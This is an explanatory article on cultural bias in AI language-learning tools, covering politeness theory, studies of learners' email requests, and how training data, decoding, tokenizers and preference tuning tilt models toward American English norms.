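# Cultural bias in AI language-learning tools: its sources, its effects on teaching pragmatics, and ways to reduce it

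## What learners of pragmatics have to learn, and where AI tools come in

Language learners now practise conversation with chatbots, and many let AI software correct or rewrite their emails and essays. Most of these tools run on large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of it, and the best-known models learn mostly from English. Such a tool can write faultless Italian or Japanese and still phrase requests, refusals and apologies roughly as an American would. This is an example of cultural bias, in which a tool's output systematically favours some communities' norms where others apply. It mainly affects pragmatics, which is how people use and interpret language in social situations, as distinct from grammar and dictionary meaning.

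### Speech acts, and the two kinds of knowledge behind them

In the 1950s the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that speaking is often a way of doing something. *How inclusive large language models can be?* (2025), a review of AI in the teaching of Italian, gives the example "I will cook the dinner tonight". Someone who says this makes a commitment that others will rely on. Requests, refusals, apologies and compliments are also acts of this kind, called speech acts. The words may not state the act directly. A polite refusal, for example, seldom contains "no". A guest who answers an invitation with "I have an exam on Monday" has refused, and the host has to infer the refusal.

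Working out what a speaker means depends on habits that people from different cultures may not share. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes an office exchange in which someone asks whether a report will be ready by five o'clock. An American who doubts it might simply say no. A Japanese colleague may signal hesitation by replying that it is possible, and an American who reads a literal translation will take that for a yes.

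Pragmatic competence is the ability to say and understand what fits the situation and the people in it. Linguists distinguish two kinds of knowledge behind this ability, and a learner can have either without the other. Pragmalinguistic knowledge is knowing which wordings perform a speech act and how strong or soft each one is. Sociopragmatic knowledge is knowing what a community considers appropriate to say, to whom, and when.

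In *Pragmatic development in the instructed context*, Nguyen asked thirteen Vietnamese students of English to judge sample emails to professors, and both gaps appeared. One email asked for feedback "as soon as possible", and only one student remarked that the phrase adds pressure. The others seem to have missed its force, which is a pragmalinguistic gap. Two students thought the same email needed no softening because giving feedback is a professor's duty. They may have understood the English perfectly well but, at least by the standards their teachers had in mind, they misjudged what a student may expect of a professor, which is a sociopragmatic gap.

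In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas described pragmatic failure, in which a speaker is grammatical but listeners misunderstand her or judge her rude, cold or odd. Nguyen cites a study by Maria Economidou-Kogetsidis of 200 English emails from Greek Cypriot students to their professors. The emails contained mostly direct requests and few softeners, and a good many had no greeting. Native-speaking professors thought many of the emails disrespectful. Thomas worried that listeners make allowances for bad grammar but attribute pragmatic failure to bad character. If she is right, software that corrects a learner's grammar but leaves the directness alone may do some harm, because it removes the reader's reason to be lenient.

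### Weighing a request

The standard account of why one request needs more softening than another comes from Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, who wanted to explain why polite speech takes such similar forms in different languages and cultures. They start from face, the public self-image that politeness protects. Face has a positive side, the wish to be liked and approved of, and a negative side, the wish to be free from imposition. A request threatens the hearer's negative face, and a clumsy one costs the asker some positive face as well. Brown and Levinson give the weight of any such face-threatening act as a sum:

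W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition, as the culture in question ranks it. When a professor asks a student for a favour, P drops to zero, so the request weighs less than if the student asked the professor for a favour of the same size. As the weight, W, rises, the speaker should choose a more cautious strategy.

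All three quantities are matters of degree, as the University of Oregon's *Solidarity (Social Distance), Severity (Rank of Imposition) and Power*, a teaching page, stresses. Brown and Levinson did not explain how to put numbers on them. Hoebe (2001), in *Predicting Politeness Strategies in English Conversation*, supplied a scale: D and P run from 0 to 3, and R from 1 to 3, on the grounds that every utterance imposes a little. W then falls between 1 and 9. Hoebe placed the politeness strategies on the same nine points. Here they are with wordings for a student who wants more time for a paper:

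- Bald on record, at 1, makes no effort to soften: "Give me until Friday."
- Positive politeness, at 4, leans on friendliness and common ground: "Hi Anna, you were right about that dataset, it's a monster! OK if I send the paper on Friday?"
- Negative politeness, at 6, plays down the imposition and leaves a way out: "I was wondering whether it might be possible to submit my paper on Friday, if that is not inconvenient."
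- Off record, at 9, only hints: "I have been ill since Monday and the paper is still not finished." The professor may offer more time, or not.

(A mixture of positive and negative politeness sits at 5.)

Suppose there are two university communities. In the first, students use their professors' first names and argue with them over lunch. In the second, professors keep some distance and have a lot of influence over a student's career. Both communities consider an extension a moderate favour. The ratings are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

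| | D | P | R | W | Nearest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First community | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Positive politeness |
| Second community | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Negative politeness |

The student in the first community writes the cheerful note to Anna. The student in the second writes "Dear Professor Moreau", apologises for the trouble and wonders whether it might be possible. If the second community also took deadlines very seriously, R would rise to 3 and W to 8, and the student would need to write something closer to a hint than a request.

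In this example, the ratings are sociopragmatic knowledge, and matching a wording to a weight is pragmalinguistic knowledge. A student who knows every wording on the list can still send the wrong one if she uses the ratings she learned at home. A chatbot can make the same mistake. If it was trained mostly on the first community's emails, it will probably advise the second student to drop the title and cut the apology. The resulting email would be in excellent English, but the professor would not like it.

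The formula is a good way to lay out what a learner has to judge, but on Hoebe's evidence it only partly predicts what people say, and it is a poor guide to any particular sentence. Hoebe scored the speakers in three radio plays by Tom Stoppard twice, once for the politeness that D, P and R would lead one to expect and once for the average politeness of their lines. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85, but Hoebe had first multiplied both by the number of utterances each speaker had in the scene, so a talkative character would score high on both even if the formula predicted badly. A direct comparison showed significant differences overall, which came from scenes in which a speaker had fewer than ten utterances. The differences in longer scenes were not significant, but there were only about thirty such cases, too few to be conclusive. An email asking for an extension is more like a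 short scene, where the formula did worse. Hoebe attributed the misses to personal style, deliberate rudeness and the presence of an audience, among other things. The study also tested the formula only on a playwright's dialogue, not on real conversation.

Brown and Levinson treat politeness as a way of limiting damage to a person's face, which consists of their wish for approval and their wish to be left alone. Linguists who work on Japanese, including Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide, raised the more basic objection that this idea of face turns one culture's individualism into a universal. A Japanese speaker chooses forms that acknowledge her place relative to the listener, whether or not she wants anything. Tenzer and colleagues give the Japanese word for this constant reading of rank and relationship, *wakimae*. A remark to a professor about the weather threatens nobody's face, so the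 formula doesn't apply, but the remark still needs a polite verb ending.

A defender can reply that rank and distance are already in the sum, and that a community may rate them as high as it likes. That seems a fair answer for requests, but it does not account for politeness where there is no threat, or for where in a message the politeness goes. According to work by Chang and Hsu that Nguyen summarises, Chinese learners of English tend to be indirect by giving their reasons before the request, whereas English writers more often ask early and soften the verb. Both groups may be trying equally hard to be polite, but English-speaking readers can still find the Chinese order roundabout and discourteous.

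### How researchers test learners, and one course that worked

Most of the findings below about learners, and many of those about language models, come from the discourse completion task (DCT), in which people are given a situation and respond with what they would say. For example, they might have to write to a professor because they cannot finish a paper due tomorrow. Shoshana Blum-Kulka developed the method to compare native and non-native speakers of Hebrew. Its great advantage is that researchers can hold social distance and power constant while changing only the size of the favour. They can also collect hundreds of comparable answers, where real life might yield a handful.

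The weakness of a DCT is that nobody answers back and nothing is at stake. In a real conversation, the professor frowns, interrupts, or says yes before the student has finished, and the student adjusts. DCT answers therefore show what people believe they would say, which may be tidier and more polite than what they do say. The problem is smaller for email, which is already written and one-sided. It also applies to language models. Researchers can easily compare a chatbot with people by giving it the same situation, but a model whose answers match human DCT answers has matched what people think they would say, not necessarily what they say in conversation.

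Nguyen used a DCT to test whether teaching email requests has a lasting effect. The participants were 32 first-year students, all women, at a teachers' college in Vietnam. They had studied English for at least six years but had had no lessons in how to write to a professor. One class of 13 got six hours of extra teaching over four weeks on three increasingly difficult situations: asking for an appointment, asking for comments on a draft, and asking for an extension. The other class, of 19, followed the normal syllabus, which included a single 50-minute lesson on requests.

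The extra teaching was explicit, meaning the teacher talked openly about the rules. Students looked at emails and noticed the forms, heard an explanation of how form, function and situation fit together, practised, and then revised after feedback. The feedback followed a set pattern. For example, when a student wrote "Please give me more time to complete my work", the teacher replied that this was too direct, because the teacher has higher status and no obligation to agree. She then suggested "I was wondering if I could have more time" and explained that this gives the reader an option.

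Students wrote three DCT emails on each of four occasions: before the course, just after it, one month later and eight months later. Raters scored each email out of 5 for appropriateness, giving a total out of 15. The taught class had a median of 9 before the course and 11 on all three later tests, while the control class stayed between 8 and 9. The improvement was easiest to see in the form of address. Before the course, 11 of the taught class's 39 emails gave the professor the correct academic title. Just after it, 37 did, but eight months later the number had fallen to 31.

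Two points out of 15 is a modest gain, though it lifted the class from Nguyen's "not so appropriate" band into "adequately appropriate", and eight months is a long time for a classroom study. The result calls for caution because the two raters were also the two instructors, and each class had a different teacher. The taught class also spent far more time on the subject than the control class, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of explicit explanation from that of extra hours. Nguyen also asked for real emails but got only five, because the students rarely wrote to anyone in English.

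Still, the result fits what Nguyen reports from elsewhere. Taiwanese graduate students who emailed a native-speaking instructor for twelve weeks, without guidance, hardly changed their greetings and closings. In a study by Shawn Ford, students improved after one 50-minute lesson but then lost the gain. Exposure alone seems to do little, and the effect of a short explanation fades. This matters for AI tools because exposure is the easiest thing for a chatbot to provide.

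### Three kinds of tool

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, has no syllabus. The learner can ask it to play a professor, request an extension from it, and then ask whether the request was polite. Within seconds, and as often as the learner likes, it will produce the same kind of feedback as Nguyen's teacher, with a problem, a better wording and a reason. But the reason contains a claim about some society, such as that professors expect deference, and the learner usually can't check which society the claim fits. Researchers have begun to test whether this kind of practice improves learners' speech acts.

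Purpose-built apps put a language model, or something simpler, inside a course. The developer writes the scenarios, gives the conversation partner a name and a manner, and decides what counts as a good answer. This makes practice more orderly, but it also means the developer has chosen a target norm (the community's way of speaking that a lesson or tool takes as its model), and the learner may never know about that choice.

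Writing assistants correct or rewrite text that the learner is about to send to a real person, or suggest a friendlier or more formal tone. An assistant that only swaps one sentence for another supplies the better wording but, unlike the teacher in Vietnam, does not identify the problem or give the reason. *How inclusive large language models can be?* warns that learners who rely on such help may leave judgements of politeness to the tool and lose practice in making them. This argument is plausible but theoretical, with no trial to support it. Machine translation does a similar job for people who draft in their first language (L1) because writing in a later one (L2) is too hard. Tenzer and colleagues studied translated workplace emails, including a request for a later deadline, because an American-style request can sound abrupt when translated word for word into Japanese.

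### Three faults under one name

People who complain of cultural bias in these tools may be describing different problems. It helps to separate them because they call for different evidence and remedies.

The most obvious fault is that a tool can apply the wrong social norms to the target language. A learner who asks for Italian, for example, can get Italian words that follow English social habits. *How inclusive large language models can be?* argues that models trained mainly on English should be expected to produce sentences that are grammatical but sound awkward or out of place to Italian speakers. The review is mostly conceptual and does not report how often this happens. To measure that, researchers have to compare a tool's output with what speakers in the target community say or accept.

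A tool can also get a norm right for one group and present it as the norm for the whole language. For example, studies that Nguyen cites found that many American students used first names with professors to show friendliness, while British students did not favour informal address and some of their lecturers wanted a clear boundary. (The studies date from 2001 and 2009, so habits may have changed.) A chatbot that teaches "Hi Susan" as the English way to write to a professor is right about some Americans but misinforms a student going to Britain. Comparing the tool only with American speakers would not reveal this error.

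AI tools can also erase the learner's own way of speaking. One of Nguyen's students, called Anne in the study, wrote to a Vietnamese tutor in English more than a year after the course. She opened with "Dear Ms." and the tutor's first name, which breaks English convention but is the respectful way to address a female teacher in Vietnamese. She wrote "Ms." and the full name to her native English-speaking tutor, so she evidently knew the difference and chose the Vietnamese form. A writing assistant that follows the English convention would probably have "corrected" the greeting. Evidence for this fault comes from comparing the learner's text before and after the tool edits it, and from finding out whether she wanted the change.

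A tool can still teach a target norm without being biased. It is biased when it applies a norm where a different one holds, or hides the fact that learners have a choice. Nguyen's course taught students to use the correct title, ask indirectly, and not thank people in advance for something they have not agreed to do. Students who have to write to professors with those expectations are better off knowing them, even though linguists dispute how much authority native speakers should have over such norms. The course also had students compare Vietnamese and English habits and discuss whether to follow the L2 norm, keep the L1 norm or blend the two, and how each choice might affect the reader. None of the students addressed a professor by first name before or after the course.

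Fixing one fault in an AI tool can make another worse. Retraining a chatbot on thousands of emails by American graduate students should improve its American English, but it will also make the chatbot even more likely to present American habits as English in general. A writing assistant that leaves every unusual greeting alone suits Anne, who chose hers deliberately, but it doesn't help a classmate who writes the same words to a professor in Manchester because nobody has told her how English titles work. The assistant can't distinguish the two cases by the greeting alone, so it would have to ask who the email is for and whether the writer chose the form on purpose.

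## How training text puts cultural bias into a language model

A language model learns from its text collection in a first stage called pretraining. Nobody writes rules of politeness into the model at this stage. Whatever it learns about requests and refusals comes from how the people in the collection happen to phrase them, so a good deal depends on who those people are. (Later training, and the language in which a learner types, also change the result.)

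### Whose text it is

English was the language of 49.5% of websites on 15 August 2026, ahead of Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). English's share had barely changed in a year. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) also puts English at nearly half of all web addresses, and reports that the languages of poorer countries have too little text online, even languages with hundreds of millions of speakers.

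English makes up an even larger share of training collections than of the web. Developers seldom publish the breakdown by language, so Takase and Honda (2026) estimated it in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*. They had each model write 100,000 passages with no prompt and ran a language detector over the results, assuming that a model with no prompt will write in each language about as often as that language occurred in training. For comparison, they ran the same detector over a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most training collections draw on. The table gives some of their percentages.

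| | English | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Even Qwen, a Chinese model, appears to have been trained on about three times as much English as Chinese. To check their method, Takase and Honda applied it to Llama 2, whose developers published its language breakdown. The estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the published one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80), which supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages. The estimates also come from small versions of models released in 2024 and 2025, and the makers of the leading commercial chatbots may use a different mix of languages.

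A small share can still be a lot of text. By the same estimate, Llama 3.1 was trained on about 274 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Japanese. But the amount of Japanese text does seem to matter for cultural knowledge. On JAQKET, a set of questions about Japan, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 27.5. Sarashina 2.2, a Japanese model less than half that size, was trained on roughly eight times as much Japanese and scored 68.2. The two models scored almost the same on school mathematics in English.

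Within English training text, American forms outnumber British ones. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British spellings and vocabulary and counted them in six public training collections. American forms made up 73% (in Wikipedia) to 87% (in a collection of books) of the spellings counted, and 61% to 75% of the vocabulary.

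African American Language, the variety that many Black Americans speak, lacks the backing that British English has from newspapers, universities and a government, and it hardly appears in training text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a classifier over twelve collections of training text. It found the variety in 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama, a widely used collection, and in no more than 0.18% of any other. Even these figures are probably too high, because three native speakers who read a sample of the documents the classifier had picked out found features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

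Some of the genuine examples of African American English were hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people make everyday requests. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) used spontaneous conversation for its tests because so much of the available text in this variety is performance. Developers also use automatic filters to remove low-quality pages, and most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English.

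### How prediction can turn a majority into a rule

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program then adjusts the model to make the word that actually came next more likely. The penalty for each word in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a word given a probability near zero produces a large penalty.

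Here is an invented case. A collection contains 100 texts in which a host offers a guest some tea. In 90 of them the guest accepts at once. In the other 10 the guest declines and accepts only when the host insists, as Persian etiquette often requires (researchers have tested models on this very custom). If the model gives probability p to accepting at once, its average penalty is

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

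This is smallest when 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9, so the model learns the proportion in the texts without exaggerating it.

Exaggeration can come in when the model writes, because the software still has to pick one option from the probabilities. This step is called decoding, and developers have several ways to do it:

| How the software picks | Accepts at once, out of 100 |
|---|---|
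| At random, using the learned probabilities | 90 |
| At random, after sharpening them (a "temperature" of 0.7) | about 96 |
| At random, but only among the top options that together reach 85% | 100 |
| Always the likeliest option | 100 |

A temperature of 0.7 means raising each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescaling, which favours the options that were already more likely. The 85% cut-off removes the polite refusal because accepting at once reaches 90% by itself. In the last two rows, the output no longer reflects the people who wrote a tenth of the texts. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), a study of how decoding affects bias, cites earlier work making a similar point, that bias statistics stay stable only if outputs behave like random draws from what the model learned.

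The toy case leaves out context. A model predicts from all the preceding text, so if that text says the host lives in Isfahan and the collection has enough Iranian texts, the model can learn a separate proportion for Iran. It falls back on the overall 0.9 when nothing indicates where the guest is, or when there are too few Iranian texts to learn from. A learner who types "My neighbour has offered me tea, what should I say?" has given the model almost no information about where they are, and will probably get the majority's answer.

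It is less clear whether real models enlarge majorities in this way, but figures from Nayeem and Rafiei allow a rough check. Besides counting word pairs, they built a classifier that compares short runs of words with American and British books. It rated 72% to 80% of the text in the six collections as American. They then put general questions to ten models, asking only for an answer in English, and the classifier rated 66% to 79% of the answers as American. The American majority was about as large in the answers as in the collections, so there is no sign of a large exaggeration. The comparison is loose, because the six collections are not the ones used to train GPT-4o or Gemini, and the classifier makes mistakes (it was right about 93% of the time on news articles).

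*Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models for stereotypes in a Nepali setting, also casts doubt on decoding as the main cause. Sampling words at random instead of always taking the most likely one changed little, and the study concluded that the bias is embedded in the models. However, the random sampling used a temperature of 0.7, and one condition added an 85% cut-off. As the table shows, when one option is much more likely than the rest, these settings differ very little from always taking that option. Sampling from the learned probabilities with no cut-off would have been a fairer test.

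### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers can trace a model's answer to particular texts only if its training collection is public and searchable. For *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used OLMo-7B, a small open model, and developed a method called MEMOed. They gave the model openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures, with a similar set about clothing. A second model picked out 2,370 foods and 1,002 garments from the completions.

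MEMOed then checks whether the training text ties an item, such as miso soup, to a culture:

1. It retrieves the documents that contain the item and looks for mentions of the culture.
2. A document counts as evidence if it mentions that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined, and the item and the culture are close enough for the model to have read them in one stretch (2,048 tokens). If the culture has only half to all of the others' mentions, the two must be within two sentences of each other.
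3. The culture's score is the number of documents that count, divided by all documents containing the item.
4. If the score is far above those of the other cultures for which the model produced the item (at least 2.6 standard deviations above the mean), MEMOed classes the item as memorized for that culture. A simpler rule applies when the model produced the item for only a handful of cultures.

Biryani passes this test for some cultures, but roast turkey does not. To check MEMOed, Li and colleagues asked 257 people born in eight of the countries which items were emblematic of their culture. The answers agreed fairly well with MEMOed's results, more so for clothing than for food. Some disagreements are reasonable. For example, MEMOed counts business suits as memorized for Japan because many people wear them there, though few would call them a symbol of the country.

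The model had memorized more items for cultures that appear in more training documents, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It had memorized at least one food item for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one clothing item for only 45. When it had nothing specific to a culture, it tended to give items that it produced for every culture, such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts. These made up 79% of the food responses and 91% of the clothing responses. Memorized items averaged 4% of food responses and under 1% of clothing responses, but the share varied widely between cultures. About 42% of the food responses for Mexico contained a memorized item, while none of those for Trinidad did.

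The model also attributed items from well-documented cultures to less documented ones. For example, it described Koreans as wearing kimonos, although MEMOed links the kimono to Japan. About 11% of food responses and 4% of clothing responses contained this kind of misattribution. The more documents a culture had on the topic, the more often the model attributed its items to other cultures.

Some of the generic answers may be correct. A neighbour from Ghana may well be wearing a shirt, and Li and colleagues accept that "meat" could be right for anyone. Decoding does not explain the generic answers, because the study sampled words at close to the learned probabilities, so these answers were already the likely ones after pretraining. Nearly all the generic garments appeared in the training text at least a thousand times as often as the memorized ones.

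Li and colleagues did not remove documents and retrain the model, so the evidence that frequency causes the pattern is correlational. OLMo-7B is also very small by late-2026 standards. A current model would presumably name many more Trinidadian dishes if asked, but it wouldn't necessarily mention them unprompted.

### Why Arab names are harder in Arabic

A shortage of text is only one source of cultural bias. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) built a test called CAMeL-2 from 58,086 names associated with Arab or Western culture. These are names of places, people, authors, food, drinks, sports clubs and places of worship. The test also includes 367 short texts from Arabic social media, each with a gap where a name fits. All the names and texts are in both Arabic and English, so researchers can change the language and keep everything else the same.

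In one task, a model reads a text and must pick out the name. When the text was in Arabic, Llama 3.3 found 95.6% of the Western places but only 80.7% of the Arab ones. In English it found 99.9% and 98.6%, a gap of about one point instead of 15. Women's first names followed the same pattern. But Llama did slightly better on Arab drinks and authors than on Western ones, even in Arabic. A second task used texts that only an Arab name suits and measured how often a model rated a Western name as more probable. Models did this less often in English in nearly all cases, although food and drink caused difficulty in both languages.

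A shortage of text about Arab culture seems to explain only part of the problem. If it were the only cause, one would expect models to do better on Arab names in Arabic, where the names are more common. Naous and Xu sorted the names by how often they occur in a large web archive. Models did best on names in the middle of the range. They did poorly on names that occur fewer than ten times, as one would expect from a shortage, but also on names that occur more than a million times, especially in Arabic.

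Many of the very frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. *Makloube*, for example, is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped". A model that identified it in an English sentence missed it in the Arabic version, but identified "lasagna", which has only one meaning, in both. Most of the models reached nearly 90% accuracy on the most frequent Arab place names with one meaning, but even the largest barely reached 70% on those with several. Western names are rarely ambiguous in Arabic because they are foreign words spelled in Arabic letters. Arab names also stop being ambiguous when they are spelled in English letters.

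Other languages that use the Arabic script add to the confusion. For example, the name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled the same as the Persian word for "weight". Accuracy was lower for names that were more common in Persian, Urdu, Pashto, Kurdish and Tajik text. The drop was largest for places and foods and smaller for first names, probably because they are also first names in those languages.

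The way text is split up for a model seems to make this worse. Before pretraining, a program called a tokenizer builds a fixed list of text pieces, called tokens, usually by joining pieces that often occur together. Frequent words become single tokens, while rare words stay split into several. So when a place name is also a common word, both get the same single token, and the model can only distinguish them by the surrounding text. Naous and Xu found that models did worst on single-token names and better on names that the tokenizer splits. The problem was most obvious in ARBERT, an Arabic-only model with an unusually large list of 93,000 tokens.

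Tokenizers also treat British and American English differently, but in the opposite direction. In the nine tokenizers that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, distinctively British vocabulary needed 13% to 19% more tokens than the American equivalents. The Arabic results suggest that splitting a word is not harmful in itself. But even when sentences had equal numbers of tokens, all ten models that Nayeem and Rafiei tested rated the British version as less likely. A developer who reuses an American tokenizer also adopts its treatment of British words. They found that StableLM 2, a model from a British company, splits all these words exactly as OpenAI's GPT-4 does.

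CAMeL-2 therefore attributes part of the apparent preference for Western culture in Arabic to the model's difficulty with ambiguous words, which training on more Arabic would not necessarily fix. The evidence is again correlational, and Naous and Xu had to use a public archive as a substitute for the companies' training data, which outsiders cannot see.

### From food and place names to politeness

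None of this measures politeness. A program can search for a dish by name, and it is usually clear whether the dish belongs to a given cuisine. "I was wondering if I could have more time" belongs to no particular country, and it may suit one professor but sound stiff to another. To trace that sentence as MEMOed traces miso soup, a researcher would need to know who wrote it to whom, how well they knew each other and how large the favour was. Web documents rarely state these facts, which correspond to power, distance and imposition in Brown and Levinson's formula.

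The same gap affects the model. If its training text contains a million polite requests but little information about the people involved, it should become good at the wordings (pragmalinguistic knowledge) but less reliable about when a community expects them (sociopragmatic knowledge). The food results suggest that it might then rely on all-purpose polite phrases, the equivalents of "chicken" and "jeans". Ambiguity could also be a problem, since words like "sorry" are common and have several uses. These are guesses by analogy, however, and names of dishes are very different from requests for an extension.

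The evidence that the collections contain little everyday talk is stronger. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used a large English web collection whose documents are labelled by type of text. Information pages came to 695 billion tokens and "spoken" text to 32 billion, about 1% of the total for the nine main types. The collection held nearly ten times as much machine translation as spoken text. The spoken text consists of things like interviews and speeches, not everyday conversation.

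Discussion forums, at 314 billion tokens, are closer to conversation, but many of their users are strangers who will never meet. Novels contain plenty of dialogue, but it is invented. Recordings are limited too. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) notes that public records of real group conversations come largely from government meetings and debates.

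Developers may also have a reason to leave out conversational text. Myntti and colleagues trained small models on different mixtures of text and found that adding forum posts or spoken text to a mix of instructions, descriptions and opinion pieces lowered the models' average test scores. But the tests mostly covered science, general knowledge and common sense, and none involved turning down an invitation. A team that selects training text by such scores could remove some of the best material on politeness without noticing any loss.

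The most direct evidence on politeness forms comes from Hindi and Bengali, whose grammar requires a choice that English does not. To say "She is a doctor" in Hindi, a speaker must use either a respectful pronoun and verb or plain ones. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examined the openings of 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language about people, gods, animals and fictional characters. Bengali articles used the respectful forms in 86.6% of cases and Hindi articles in 77.9%. Writers in both languages used them more often for the famous and the old, and less often for the young, the infamous and foreigners.

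Wikipedia articles also used respectful forms less often for women than for men, particularly in Hindi. The study's ratios imply that men received these forms about 82% of the time and women 68% in Hindi, compared with 88% and 85% in Bengali. GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with native speakers on 93% of a Hindi sample and 85% of a Bengali one, so the Bengali figures are less certain. A model that learned respectful forms from Hindi Wikipedia would therefore learn to use them less often for women, and a student who practised with it might never find out that this pattern came from the training text.

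Mukherjee and colleagues then had six language models write about or translate sentences about 1,000 such figures, and the models did not simply reproduce Wikipedia's habits. Their use of respectful forms varied with the task and the language, and they favoured different groups. This counts against the idea that a model copies the proportions in its training text, but does not refute it, because Wikipedia is a small part of what these models are trained on, and people on Hindi forums may use the forms quite differently. Training after pretraining may also explain the mismatch, since *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) found that it can make models more sensitive to what is socially appropriate. Mukherjee and colleagues studied only how writers refer to someone in the third person, whereas a learner usually needs to know how to address someone directly.

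## How post-training, prompt language and app design change the bias

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Given a student's question about how to word an email, it might continue with a second question, as a web page of frequently asked questions would. Post-training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions in a particular style. The bias can then shift again with the language a learner types in, and with the app's lessons and its instructions to the model.

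### How raters' tastes become a habit

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) divides post-training into two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good answers to example prompts. In preference tuning, another AI or human raters rank different answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by first training a separate "reward model" to predict the raters' choices, then training the model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of ranked answers.

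Both methods usually assume that each answer has a score, r, and that the chance of raters preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In an invented example, a learner wants an email asking for an extension, and 70% of raters prefer a cheerful, direct version to a formal, apologetic one. The scores of the two versions must then differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose the model wrote both kinds equally often before preference tuning. In theory, tuning multiplies the odds of the cheerful email by e^(0.85/β), where β is a setting that limits how far the model may move from its starting point.

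| β | Cheerful emails, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 84 |
| 0.2 | 99 |
| 0.1 (a common choice for DPO) | more than 99.9 |

So a preference that 70% of raters share can become something the assistant does nearly every time. Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect, but here the change is part of the model itself, so random sampling will not bring the formal email back. Real training stops short of this theoretical result, so the percentages indicate only the direction of the change. The formula also gives each answer one score, regardless of who is judging. If raters in Chicago and Osaka disagree because each is right about their own professors, the training treats the disagreement as noise unless the prompt mentions where the professor is.

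The raters seldom represent the people who will use the model. Ryan and colleagues note that an early and influential RLHF project relied mostly on English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. GPT-4 was the rater for three of the four chat models they studied, so those models were trained on GPT-4's preferences. Some developers rely partly on written principles instead, but Pourdavood (2026) points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that particular people write those too.

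Raters mostly reward the helpful, explicit and friendly manner of a good assistant, which is itself a style of politeness. An assistant that turns down a request will typically apologise, state plainly that it can't help, and offer an alternative. This suits a help desk, but a guest who declined an invitation the same way would sound blunt in many places. A learner who practises with the assistant meets this style every day. Ryan and colleagues also cite findings that RLHF makes answers longer and more assertive and reduces grounding, the small checks speakers use to make sure they understand each other. An assistant that checks less will presumably be slower to ask who an email is for.

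### Models before and after post-training

Ryan and colleagues tested nine versions of two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, to see what each step of post-training changes. One test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The players were American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English, and the model had to guess the word from their conversation. Before post-training, accuracy was similarly low for all three groups, at roughly 5% for Llama and 8% for Mistral. One round of fine-tuning then raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Across the models, the gap between groups grew from about one point to as much as 17.1.

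Most of that gap came from the example answers, while preference tuning had much less effect. One set of examples, UltraChat, was 99.9% English. Another was 13% non-English by accident, which seems to have helped the model answer questions in several other languages.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Post-training moved every model closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but made little difference relative to Brazil, Germany and Australia.

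An assistant does not necessarily pick up the preferences of the reward model that scores its answers during training. The reward model for a chatbot called Starling gave higher scores to an assistant that claimed to come from an English-speaking Western country. On a set of questions from Reddit about countries, the reward model rated 99.4% of other countries below the United States. The chatbot trained with it did not seem to pick up this bias.

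These models are old, but newer studies also find that post-training can add a good deal of bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured the bias of a small model from OLMo, a family of open models whose makers publish the intermediate versions. The bias was 35.8% after fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after a last round of reinforcement learning. Most of the growth was in what the study calls the "shallow" part of the bias, while the "deep" part stayed close to its pretrained level.

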